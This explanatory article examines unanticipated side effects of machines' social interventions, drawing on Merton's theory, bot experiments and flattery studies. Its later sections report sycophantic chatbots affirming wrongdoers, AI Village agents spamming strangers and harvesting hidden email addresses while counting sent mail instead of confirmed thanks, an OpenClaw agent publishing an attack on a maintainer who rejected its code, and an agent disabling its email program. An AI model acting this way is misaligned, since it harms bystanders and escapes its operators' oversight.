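# Unanticipated side effects of social interventions by machines

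## What is an unanticipated side effect of a machine's social intervention?

An unanticipated side effect of a machine's social intervention is a result that nobody behind the intervention foresaw when a computer program influenced how people treat one another or what they believe. These effects can be good or bad, and they can reach people who never dealt with the program. Sociologists have long asked why deliberate action so often turns out differently from the plan. The question now has practical importance for machines because AI systems write to strangers and negotiate for their users, often with no person choosing each step.

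Two friends, for example, quarrel over a cancelled holiday, and one of them asks an AI assistant to draft an apology. The draft is courteous and complete, but it does not sound like her. Her friend guesses that an AI wrote it, decides that the apology took no effort, and sends a two-line reply. Over the next months the two write to each other less often, and a third friend, who used to see them together, has to invite them separately. The draft could as easily have ended the quarrel by leaving out an accusation that the sender would have included, and the third friend would still see the two together.

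The draft was a social intervention, which is an action that changes, or is meant to change, how people behave towards one another or what they believe. Its purpose was to make peace. Any other result, welcome or not, is a side effect, so the cooling between the two friends and the third friend's trouble are both side effects. An indirect effect reaches a person through other people's reactions, without any contact with the machine. Only the third friend's trouble is indirect, because she never read the message.

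The machine may be simple or elaborate. A bot is a program that acts through an account or a player's position in a group, often by fixed rules. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and can stop it. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups that mix people and machines, calls a machine's behaviour social if it influences what others do and they influence it in turn. By this definition, even a crude program that bids in online auctions can behave socially without understanding people.

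Research on AI assistants has mostly looked at the one person who uses them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, found 58 studies in which an assistant built around one user came to involve somebody else. In one study, about shared accounts, private prompts on a disagreement later became material for a confrontation between the people concerned. Chen and colleagues use "indirect involvement" for cases where a person does not operate the assistant but appears in its data, is picked up by its microphone or is in the path of its output. Indirect involvement differs from an indirect effect because it includes a bystander whom the microphone picks up but excludes the third friend, whom the assistant never registered. They also kept only studies that showed a risk, so their 118 cases cannot show how often good side effects occur.

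### How common personal agents are

Personal agents reached a mass public in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States and Canada on 8 September, and CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people set up accounts in the first month and a half. The number of accounts overstates use. A few weeks after the launch, a little over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal data behind The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later told investors that around a quarter of users turned to it daily, as Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports, which would make some 2.5 million people a day. Muse launched in Britain in November. On 2 December OpenAI opened its own personal agents, called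 dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) gives a figure of more than 100 million paying ChatGPT subscribers, which is best read as a rough ceiling on how many people could have a dot, because it doesn't show how many have set one up.

Muse is most often used for shopping, but Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) also describes it negotiating for its user, making unprompted suggestions, and remembering friends' diets before it sends dinner invitations. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a clash in the plan for a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. Some interventions are as small as a reminder. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) cites a Reuters report on problems that Meta's staff had raised with Muse, including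 a reminder to an employee to answer a relative's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

These figures count only account holders, so they leave out the relative, the dinner guests and the volunteers. To judge how far side effects could reach, one would want to know how many people like them there are. That number may soon be hard to define, because Zuckerberg has sketched a "Muse network" in which different people's agents work together, as described in Cadena 3's *Muse de Meta supera los 10 millones de usuarios*.

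### Unintended and unanticipated

People often use "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms, both in everyday speech and in much of social science. The sociologist Robert K. Merton distinguished them in the article that opened the modern discussion, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), but by *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1968) he was using them interchangeably, and the habit spread. The difference matters because an effect can be unintended but anticipated. A doctor who prescribes a drug does not intend the nausea it may cause, but she knows about the risk and has weighed it against the cure. Calling the nausea "unintended" is accurate, but it hides the fact that she made a choice, and with it the question of whether the choice was right. Similarly, a company that describes an effect of its agent as unintended has not said whether it knew the effect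 might occur.

| | Anticipated | Unanticipated |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | Researchers place bots that make occasional random moves among players who must coordinate, in order to help them, and the group finds a solution sooner. | Impossible for a single actor. With two: a developer builds an assistant to revive neglected friendships, and a user who wanted only a calendar finds himself back in touch with an old friend. |
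| **Unintended** | An assistant collects information from its user's colleagues, and its developer knows that answering will cost them time. | A bidding program wins an auction in the last seconds, and the beginner whom it outbid becomes less likely to enter another. |

The findings about coordination and auctions come from the review by Tsvetkova et al., and the finding about the burden on colleagues comes from a study that Chen et al. cover. The calendar example is invented. When one person does everything, the top-right cell stays empty, because nobody can aim at a result without anticipating it. With machines, the cell can be filled because one party often intends a result that another doesn't anticipate.

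The claim that nobody foresaw the beginner's retreat from auctions is itself a guess, though a fairly safe one. The owner of a bidding program wants the item and has little reason to think about the next sale. The owner seems to gain almost nothing from last-second bidding, since the studies that Tsvetkova and colleagues cite found that it gives buyers a negligible advantage or none. The next seller is affected indirectly, by having one fewer bidder. Placing a real case in the right-hand column requires evidence of what people knew at the time, which outsiders seldom have.

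### Merton's five sources

Merton asked what keeps an actor from foreseeing the results of an action. He named five sources: ignorance, error, immediate interest, basic values, and predictions that change what they predict. Mica (2015) writes in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* that sociologists almost unanimously credit his article with starting their debate on the subject. But Merton had in mind a single person or organisation that has the purpose, holds the knowledge and acts. When a machine intervenes, these roles are spread over the machine, its developer and its operator, and the five sources do not fit all three equally well.

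Ignorance applies to all of them, though each lacked different knowledge. The assistant that drafted the apology had only the request and perhaps some old emails. Its developer knew from tests how the model writes on average but knew nothing about either friend. The user knew her friend well but did not know how the draft would read to someone who suspected a machine had written it. Together they may have known enough to foresee the cool reply. Merton stressed that acquiring knowledge takes time and effort that an actor may not be able to spare, and here much of that effort would go into bringing together what separate parties already know. Machines sometimes do this badly. In one study that Chen and colleagues describe, agents sent to gather information from several people failed to contact everyone relevant, or stopped before they had what they needed.

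By "error", Merton mainly meant habit, the assumption that what worked before will work again. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe machines as more persistent and less adaptable than people. They cite a group-formation game in which bots trained on human play adjusted so slowly that mixed groups did worse than groups of only people or only bots. That evidence comes from older and simpler programs than today's agents, which can change course in the middle of a task, so machines may be contributing less to this kind of error. The human contribution is not shrinking. A developer makes this error by trusting tests with one user at a time, and an operator makes it by approving the twentieth draft unread because the first nineteen were fine.

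Immediate interest, as Merton describes it, means that an actor wants the near result so much that it ignores the others. A machine can ignore them without wanting anything. One of Meta's examples of what Muse can do is sell a car for more, and that goal doesn't include the buyer's later trust in private sellers unless training or an instruction adds it. Trading and pricing algorithms are similar, since their owners typically design them for their own benefit, though Tsvetkova and colleagues note that the market sometimes gains too. Merton's description applies directly to developers and operators. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on the transactions that Muse facilitates. This gives the company a reason to look at completed sales first, while the user's immediate interest is the refund.

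Basic values are a less obvious cause. Someone does what a value requires and, because the value requires it, does not consider what else will follow. Merton took his example from Max Weber, who described how Protestants who worked hard and spent little as a religious duty built up wealth that later weakened their piety. Whether a machine can hold values is disputed, but a rule from training can have the same effect. According to Chen and colleagues, attempts to make assistants more loyal to the user they represent in dealings with others also made them tend to refuse legitimate requests. The value in such a case is the developer's, and the machine applies it in situations the developer did not foresee. An operator can add another value by telling an agent always to be frank.

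The remaining source of unanticipated effects requires no mistake by anyone. People react to a public prediction, and their reaction can make it false. Merton's example was Marx's forecast that wealth would become more concentrated and the masses poorer, which helped spur workers to organise and so slowed the process it described. An agent that tells one user that a restaurant is quiet on Tuesdays gives good advice, but if it tells a hundred thousand users, the restaurant will be full. The developer can see that crowd and no single operator can, so this source concerns the machine and its developer far more than the person who asked. A prediction can also make itself true. If an assistant tells a user that a friend is losing interest, the user may write less and lose the friend.

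### Three levels of difference

Merton's list describes what happens within the actor. To locate where in a group the surprise arises, we can use the three levels at which, according to Tsvetkova and colleagues, a group that includes machines comes to differ from a group of people alone.

1. Machines act differently from people. The outcome shifts even if nobody knows that a machine is present and everybody else carries on as before.
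2. People act differently towards machines than towards other people. They tend to cooperate and share less with a machine, and they judge its mistakes more harshly. Machines also deal with one another.
3. Machines change how people act towards each other. The mere suspicion that one is present can be enough to alter behaviour.

All three occur in the quarrel over the holiday. The assistant writes a smoother apology than the user would have written. Once the friend guesses that the assistant wrote it, she replies as she would to a machine. Afterwards the user and the friend treat each other differently even in messages they write without a machine's help, and the friend may start to wonder whether other people's apologies are written by machines too.

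The third level matters most for side effects. A developer can observe the first by testing the machine alone and the second by watching people use it. The third appears only when people go on dealing with one another afterwards, usually out of the developer's sight. It is also how the machine indirectly affects people who have no contact with it, because those who do may change how they behave towards others. These changes can be beneficial. In the coordination experiment, the bots reduced deadlocks between human players as well as between humans and bots.

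Applying this scheme to personal agents calls for caution because Tsvetkova and colleagues exclude people who act with a bot's help, which more or less describes a user with a drafting assistant. Their evidence comes mainly from machines that participate in their own right in a market, a game or a forum. This is an inference, but the levels seem likely to apply to messages sent under a human name too, and the third perhaps most strongly, because the recipient cannot tell whether to blame the person or the machine for a given part of the message.

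### Two hard cases

One party to an intervention may foresee a side effect that another does not, so it is better to say each time who failed to anticipate it, and to count as foresight only an expectation specific enough to act on. Suppose that the developer's tests had shown that people who suspect a machine is behind an apology trust the sender less, and that the user who pressed "send" did not know this. By that standard, the developer anticipated the cool reply and the user did not. A warning on the approval screen might have been enough to help her, whereas someone would first have to discover an effect that neither of them foresaw. Calling an effect anticipated as soon as anyone involved knew of it would keep the developer answerable, but a developer could then publish a list of every conceivable harm in general terms ("may affect relationships"), and no effect would count as unanticipated.

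In the other case, the machine itself writes down the possible side effect. Many AI systems write out steps of reasoning before they act. Suppose the agent noted in its log that the friend might find the draft apology impersonal, but produced the draft anyway, and nobody opened the log. Something similar could happen with Muse. Meta says that Muse asks before it sends an email and shows its user a complete trail of what it has done and plans to do, but a user can approve the email without reading the trail.

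Neither the user nor the developer anticipated the effect. Whether the machine did depends on whether the remark influenced its draft. If the agent would have written a different draft without the remark, then the remark played the role that foresight plays in a person. If the draft would have been the same, there is little reason to say that the machine anticipated the effect, and it is often impossible to tell from the log alone which was the case. The closest of Merton's categories is ignorance, but it fits poorly, because he meant knowledge that an actor lacked or could not practically get, and here the user could have opened the file that contained the warning. To catch it, though, she would have had to read the logs of all her other messages too, and people have an agent write their letters largely to save that kind of time.

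## How can a machine change the way people treat one another?

A machine can change how people treat one another by acting as a member of their group, influencing whom they deal with, making decisions they used to settle between themselves, or advising one side of a quarrel. Researchers have tested all of these in experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of the machine, or to none. The group without the machine indicates what to expect when nobody intervenes. Everyday life rarely offers such a comparison, so nobody can say how the two friends with the cancelled holiday would have got on without the drafted apology.

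### Three bots in a colour game

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people online for a coordination game played in 230 networks of 20 positions each. Every player chose one of three colours and could change it at any time, and the group won once no two neighbours had the same colour. Players saw only their own colour and their neighbours' colours, so a player with no clash of her own might still be waiting for people she could not see. Everyone wanted a quick solution, because a bonus of up to $3 shrank as time passed and vanished after five minutes.

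Groups still often got stuck. Suppose Anna and Ben are neighbours and both are green. Each also has one orange neighbour and one purple neighbour. Whatever colour Anna or Ben picks, it clashes with one neighbour's, so neither has a reason to move. If Anna switches to orange anyway, she stops clashing with Ben but starts clashing with her orange neighbour, Carla, so she is no better off. But Carla's only other neighbour is green, so Carla can now switch to purple, which leaves no clashes.

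In most of the networks, bots replaced three people. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot switched to the colour least common among its neighbours, unless it already had that colour. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers also varied whether the bots had the positions with the most neighbours, those with the fewest, or random ones.

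Without bots, 20 of 30 groups solved the puzzle in time, and the median time was 232.4 seconds. With bots that chose at random 10% of the time and had the most neighbours, 17 of 20 groups solved it, and the median fell to 103.1 seconds. Groups with any of the other eight combinations of randomness and position did not differ significantly from the groups without bots.

The bots with no randomness failed because they never made Anna's odd move. In central positions they reduced the number of clashes, but the remaining deadlocks lasted longer, and the people around them became less willing to try an unpromising colour. Bots with 30% randomness broke up deadlocks but kept creating new clashes, and even players at the edge of the network became more erratic. Bots with 10% randomness made enough odd moves to free a stuck group and were otherwise steady. They needed central positions because a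 change there alters the problem for many neighbours at once.

Deadlocks also became shorter between people who had no bot as a neighbour. In all-human groups, players made a move that added to their clashes in about 4% of the cases where they could. With the 10% bots in the centre, well-connected people did so more often and people at the edge less often. A bot's odd choice pushed its neighbour to try something new, which changed the situation of the neighbour's neighbour for the better. Players would not have reported this benefit, though, since they became less satisfied with their neighbours the more randomly the bots behaved.

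With only twenty groups for each of the nine combinations, one combination could look good by luck. But the 10% bots in central positions also stood out in an analysis that allowed for the difficulty of each network, and they helped most where the puzzle had few solutions. Shirado and Christakis then ran the game with another 340 people who knew which of their neighbours were bots, and these groups finished about as fast as the groups that did not know.

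### Whom people deal with

The colour game had no conflict of interest, but in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), players could gain at one another's expense. Groups of 16 people played 30 rounds. In each round a player either cooperated, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents, or defected and paid nothing. A player with five cooperating neighbours gained 25 cents by cooperating and 50 cents by defecting, but if everybody defected, nobody gained anything. After each round a few players could make or break a link with another player, knowing what that person had just done.

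In most groups, the researchers gave each player one bot as an extra neighbour. Some bots also offered their human neighbour more chances to change links, and these bots differed only in the kind of change they offered. The table gives the average share of players who cooperated, across eight groups of each kind.

| What the bots offered | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots in the group | 65.1% | 36.4% |
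| A change of link with a player picked at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link to someone who had cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| The chance to drop someone who had defected | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that always cooperated but made no offers did not stop the decline, and neither did bots that copied their neighbour's last move.

Introducing selfish players to generous ones, as in the third row, is the mistake a well-meaning designer would most likely have made, because it sounds like a way to win the selfish players over. In the game, it gave defectors more people to exploit, and the cooperators stopped cooperating. Offering to cut links sounds harsher, but it let cooperators form clusters where cooperation was rewarded, and some defectors began cooperating.

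Introductions were not harmful in themselves, however. In a second experiment, with 128 people, a single bot with five links raised cooperation in groups of 16 people. The bot dropped neighbours who defected, suggested that its cooperative neighbours do the same, and offered them new cooperative contacts only once they had no defectors left to drop. Later in the game, more than half of its interventions were introductions, which had failed when bots made them from the start.

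Shirado and Christakis call cutting links a form of ostracism, and they warn that tight clusters could encourage groupthink. The cooperation rate doesn't measure what exclusion is like for the person excluded. The damage was limited in the game because a player who had lost links could cooperate in the next round and hope for new ones. By the end, the groups with bots had as many links as those without. Outside the game, someone whose friends drop him on the advice of their AI assistants may never learn what he did wrong.

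### Taking turns on a narrow road

A machine can also change how two people treat each other without being a member of their group. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people drive small robot cars over the internet, using an onboard camera to see. Two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road. A driver could swerve off the road to let the other pass, but this cut the car's speed by 75%. Drivers earned up to $1.50 per round, with less for slower trips and nothing if they crashed or took longer than 30 seconds. Each pair played ten rounds together.

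A driver gains b from a clear run, loses c by swerving by hand, and loses c\* by swerving automatically. With b = 10, c = 4 and c\* = 3, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Steering by hand | Automatic steering |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0 each (a crash) | 7 each |
| One goes straight, the other swerves | 10 and 6 | 10 and 6 |
| Both swerve by hand | 6 each | 6 each |

When drivers steer by hand, the best choice depends on what the other driver does. Swerving earns 6 instead of 0 if the other goes straight, but going straight earns 10 instead of 6 if the other swerves. Two drivers who meet repeatedly do best by taking turns going straight, which earns each an average of (10 + 6) / 2 = 8. But one of them has to give way first, without knowing whether the other will do the same next time.

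Automatic steering removes the risk of a head-on crash. If both drivers go straight, the cars swerve at the last moment and each driver gets 10 − 3 = 7. Going straight is now best whatever the other driver does, since it earns 7 instead of 6 if the other goes straight and 10 instead of 6 if the other swerves. Both therefore go straight and earn 7, although taking turns would earn each an average of 8. Shirado and colleagues call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two people who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if both had cooperated. The name fits only loosely, because two drivers who both swerve by hand get 6 each, less than if both go straight. To do better than 7 each, they have to take turns giving way.

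Drivers behaved much as expected from the table. When they steered by hand and could not communicate, they took turns in 5.3% of rounds. When they could send two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", the figure rose to 24.7%. With automatic steering, the figure was zero, with or without the messages. Automatic steering also gave drivers less reason to communicate, and the share who sent a message in a given round fell from 42.3% to 15.3%.

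Automatic braking had nearly the opposite effect. It stopped the car once in front of an obstacle and left the driver to decide what to do next. Drivers without messages then gave way to each other more often than when they had no aid, and those with messages took turns in 32.0% of rounds. Both aids dealt with the danger of a collision, but braking gave drivers time to come to an arrangement, while automatic steering made one unnecessary.

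Payoffs alone do not explain how the drivers behaved. In one version the cars had both aids, and swerving automatically cost more than swerving by hand. If c\* is 5, for example, two drivers who both go straight get only 5, so a driver again does better by giving way to someone who will not. Turn-taking should therefore have returned, but drivers who could send messages took turns in only 5.3% of rounds. The researchers suspect that people who could not crash head-on no longer saw the road as a shared problem.

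Drivers with automatic steering earned more than any others, including pairs who successfully took turns. Among drivers who could send messages, the average was 65.4 cents a round with automatic steering and 55.8 cents by hand. Automatic steering earns more than taking turns whenever c\* is less than half of c, which means less than 2 in the example, so last-second swerving must have cost little. The experiment therefore shows a loss of reciprocity but not of income. How much that matters depends on what else reciprocity does for people. Drivers were more satisfied with a counterpart who gave way to them, however much they earned, but on a real road many would gladly give up some courtesy for a faster trip with fewer crashes.

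The effect outlasted the aid, at least for a few minutes. In an additional test with 60 people, half of the pairs had automatic steering for five rounds and then drove by hand for five. They did not give way significantly more often after losing the aid. The other pairs started by hand and stopped giving way almost at once when they received the aid halfway through. These results are suggestive, but each group had only 15 pairs. The pairs that lost the aid had also never taken turns with each other, so the test shows that their way of driving persisted, but it cannot show whether an earlier habit of courtesy would have returned.

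In a follow-up study, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (2025), Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues had 240 people play the same game, half with robot cars and half with virtual ones. Drivers who steered by hand took turns in 4.7% to 24.7% of rounds, depending on the type of car and whether they could send messages. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in any version, and earnings rose again. One driver with automatic steering wrote afterwards, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver". A driver without it wrote, "We took turns staying on the road." The follow-up makes the result more reliable, but it used the same game and included all three researchers from the first study, so it doesn't show how far the result extends beyond narrow roads.

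### Flattery and the repair of quarrels

An adviser can affect a relationship by changing how one person sees the other. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users or agree with them too readily. The researchers first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum's users had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed what the writer had done in 51% of cases on average.

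The approval can be hard to spot. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. In a letter to *Science* quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls such flattery a predictable by-product of training on signals from users.

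Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how flattery affects people in a quarrel. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had found at fault in a dispute, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, all participants rated how willing they were to apologise, try to improve the situation, or change their own behaviour.

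After a flattering reply, participants were 28% and 21% less willing to repair the relationship in the imagined quarrels, and 10% less willing in the real ones. They also felt more strongly that they had been in the right. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval. This may be partly because the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often. The results did not depend on whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI. Participants still rated the flattering replies as better and were more inclined to come back for advice.

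The smaller effect in real quarrels is the more useful figure for everyday life, but the gap between 28% and 10% has more than one possible cause. People know far more about their own quarrels than about invented ones, so a few paragraphs from a chatbot may sway them less. The two kinds of quarrel also differed in other ways. For the live chats, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, partly to spare participants distress, as they explain in a preprint of the same title.

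A more serious problem is that the experiments compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral reply. The critical chatbot may have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice, which could account for part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the omission and explain that readers often read replies meant to be neutral as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, with affirming language removed. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those given the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Both sets of results can be right, because blaming someone and being unwilling to apologise are different things.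 Still, the comparison makes it risky to attribute the 10% to flattery alone.

Constant criticism, like constant approval, would not be much use to people. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, their reply to Meng's letter, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human standard is perfect for judging how much a system should agree, because people use it as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and these roles call for different amounts of agreement.

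Effects may also build up over many conversations. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues had participants discuss personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or use no chatbot at all. Those with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social contacts at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small and the measure was planned as exploratory, so the result needs repeating. The flattering chatbot probably changed the standard by which people judged their friends, so that those who felt almost as well understood by it as by their friends were less content with the friends.

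None of these studies collected responses from the other person in the quarrel, who would feel the indirect effect if an apology came late or never came. The experiments measured intentions and letters, and people do not always act on their intentions. The other person may also apologise first, in which case the chatbot's advice might make little difference.

### From simple bots and paid games to ordinary life

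The bots in the games, like the driving aids, followed a few fixed rules. A colour-game bot's whole program fits in two sentences, so the researchers could change its randomness from 10% to 30% and leave everything else alone. A language model has no equivalent setting. Its replies depend on the wording of the request and on what came before, and the randomness with which it picks words is unrelated to Anna's useful move to orange. The colour-game results therefore don't imply that an assistant should give odd advice one time in ten.

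The driving result probably carries over better because it depended on what the aid did for people, not on how it worked internally. A similar change could happen with OpenAI's example of an agent that rearranges shifts at a volunteer event. Volunteers who swap shifts among themselves have to ask for favours and later return them. If their agents arrange every swap, the rota may improve, but the volunteers may have less reason to talk to one another. An agent that pointed out a clash and left them to settle it would be more like the automatic brake. This is an analogy, not a finding, but Shirado and colleagues draw a similar one, noting that systems such as ChatGPT have moved from correcting text to making higher-level decisions on people's behalf.

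The evidence is mixed on whether it matters that people know they are dealing with a machine. In the colour game and the partner-choice game, the bots worked just as well when players knew about them. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, likewise found that cooperation in mixed groups depended on how members behaved, not on whether they were labelled as AI. But PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes research in which knowing an AI was involved reduced trust.

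Differences between the games may explain some of the disagreement. In the colour game, a player can see a bot's colour and loses nothing by responding to it. In the Trust Game, one of those PsyPost describes, a player sends money to a partner and has to hope that some of it comes back. If this explanation is right, a label would matter little when an agent proposes a time for dinner, but a good deal when it asks for a loan on its user's behalf.

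It is harder to judge how far results from paid games apply to ordinary life. The players were anonymous strangers who met for well under an hour, for a few dollars, and could say almost nothing to each other. Friends and colleagues have habits and shared memories and can talk things over, all of which could weaken a machine's influence. But they also use their assistants for months, which could strengthen it, and losing a friendship matters more than losing a bonus. Outside the laboratory, there is also no figure for what two neighbours lose when they stop doing each other favours, so nobody can work out, as one can for the cars, whether the convenience is worth it.

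Whether there is any reciprocity for a machine to disrupt can also depend on the setting. Automatic steering might stop drivers from taking turns on a narrow lane that the same few households use every day, but it can hardly do so on a motorway, where two drivers will probably never meet again. Shirado and colleagues also make this distinction, and say that their two-player game suits small, closed settings better than heavy traffic.

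The studies of flattery are closer to daily life, since people talked about their own affairs with a real language model. But Ibrahim and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and newer models may flatter less, or more skilfully. That affects how often people receive flattering replies, but not necessarily how a given reply affects them. Three weeks is also a short time in a friendship, and Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the drop in satisfaction would level off or grow over months or years.

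## How do machines come to act socially in ways nobody planned?

The bots and chatbots in those experiments did what researchers had set them up to do, but people responded in unexpected ways. Outside the laboratory, the machines themselves have sometimes acted unexpectedly. An agent may pursue a goal using the wrong measure of success, or act out a loosely written description of its character. A model may learn from users' approval to please them too much, and a pricing program may find by trial and error that high prices are profitable.

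### Kindness by email

AI Village is a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, which gives AI agents computers, email accounts and a group chat, and sets them goals. For Christmas week 2025 its co-creator, Adam Binksmith, told ten agents to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could. He added that an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces his message.

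Several agents chose to send thank-you emails, many of them to software developers. Claude Haiku sent 24 on the first day and 31 on the second, while Claude Opus sent 11 and then 12. Claude Sonnet wrote to 14 craft bloggers on the second day. Some developers hide their email addresses on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but Opus found that adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change reveals its author's email address.

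The agents carefully checked that each email had been sent, but not that anyone was glad to get it. Under a procedure they called "Law M", they looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then made sure that the sent folder had grown by one. By Christmas Day the running total stood at 157, but the agents had only one confirmed warm reply, from a Canadian chair-caning business, so the score under Binksmith's condition was about one. GPT-5.2 even told one non-profit that it need not reply, which was considerate but ruled out the confirmation that the goal required.

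The number of emails is uncertain. AI Digest's summary puts it in the hundreds, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that summary, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies and doesn't make clear whether the 157 acts belong to one agent or to all ten. Its times are also doubtful. It lists a complaint from Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, under 18:10 on Christmas Day, but the agents' logs, which Willison (2025) recovered in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, show that Opus wrote to him at about 18:28.

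Van Rossum's complaint was one word, "Stop." Dan Abramov, another developer, asked Opus to tell the entire village that spamming people was not an act of kindness. Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, responded to his thank-you note with a string of obscenities on social media and wrote that he could not remember the last time he had been so angry. Because the note to Pike was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", some people who read about it got angry at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models but had no part in running the experiment.

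On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. This ban covered only email, and the agents had already begun preparing contributions to other people's software projects instead, which also take up strangers' time. Binksmith banned those 37 minutes after the first ban. The agents then wrote a guide to "consent-centric kindness" and, at a community member's suggestion, built a web form where people could ask for help. They asked Binksmith to approve the form, but he did not do so that day.

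Willison at first thought an instruction was a weak remedy, since Sage could have closed the email accounts, but then pointed out that an agent with a web browser could register for a free account elsewhere.

### An agent with strong opinions

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, newly released software that lets people set up their own agents. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, declined the code. The maintainers want a human involved in every contribution, and they had set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he spent longer describing the task than he would have spent doing it, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it.

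The agent published a 1,100-word blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. In it, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent accused him of "gatekeeping" and of having decided that AI agents were unwelcome. Activity data that Shambaugh compiled show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in. An apology followed within the same period, but the attack stayed online.

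The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the project a social experiment. By this account, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and otherwise sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had not read the post before it appeared. When the agent passed on the complaints, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running.

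OpenClaw stores an agent's character in a text file called a "soul". This file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech and not "stand down" when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. Most of these lines have an innocent use, since a programmer who stands firm is valuable in an argument about a bug. But when Shambaugh rejected the agent's code, the agent had instructions to push back and a blog where it could publish posts without anyone reading them first.

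Nobody outside can be sure that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh gives his own odds:

- **75%** that the agent wrote the attack without the operator's instruction or approval. It worked at regular intervals around the clock, and it produced long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them.
- **20%** that the operator ordered the attack or saw it coming and approved. The operator is anonymous, could have sent the agent messages at any time, and may have invented the whole account.
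- **5%** that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. No agent was known to have done such a thing before, and people often pretend to be bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

These figures are the judgement of the man the post attacked, though he gives evidence both for and against his view. 404 Media's reporter, writing before the operator came forward, concluded that there was no way to know. AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* (2026) lists the case under a title that includes "Allegedly". The uncertainty matters here because if the operator ordered the attack, it was intended, and only what followed could be a side effect.

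Within the 75%, Shambaugh sees two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative file, which Shambaugh says would make the attack predictable, even if unintended. Or the agent may have made itself more combative by editing the file, which it had been invited to do. The operator did not know when the line about not standing down was added, so it is possible that no person wrote it.

Other loosely supervised agents have also overreacted. In one of eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent that had no tool for deleting an email disabled its entire email program to keep a secret.

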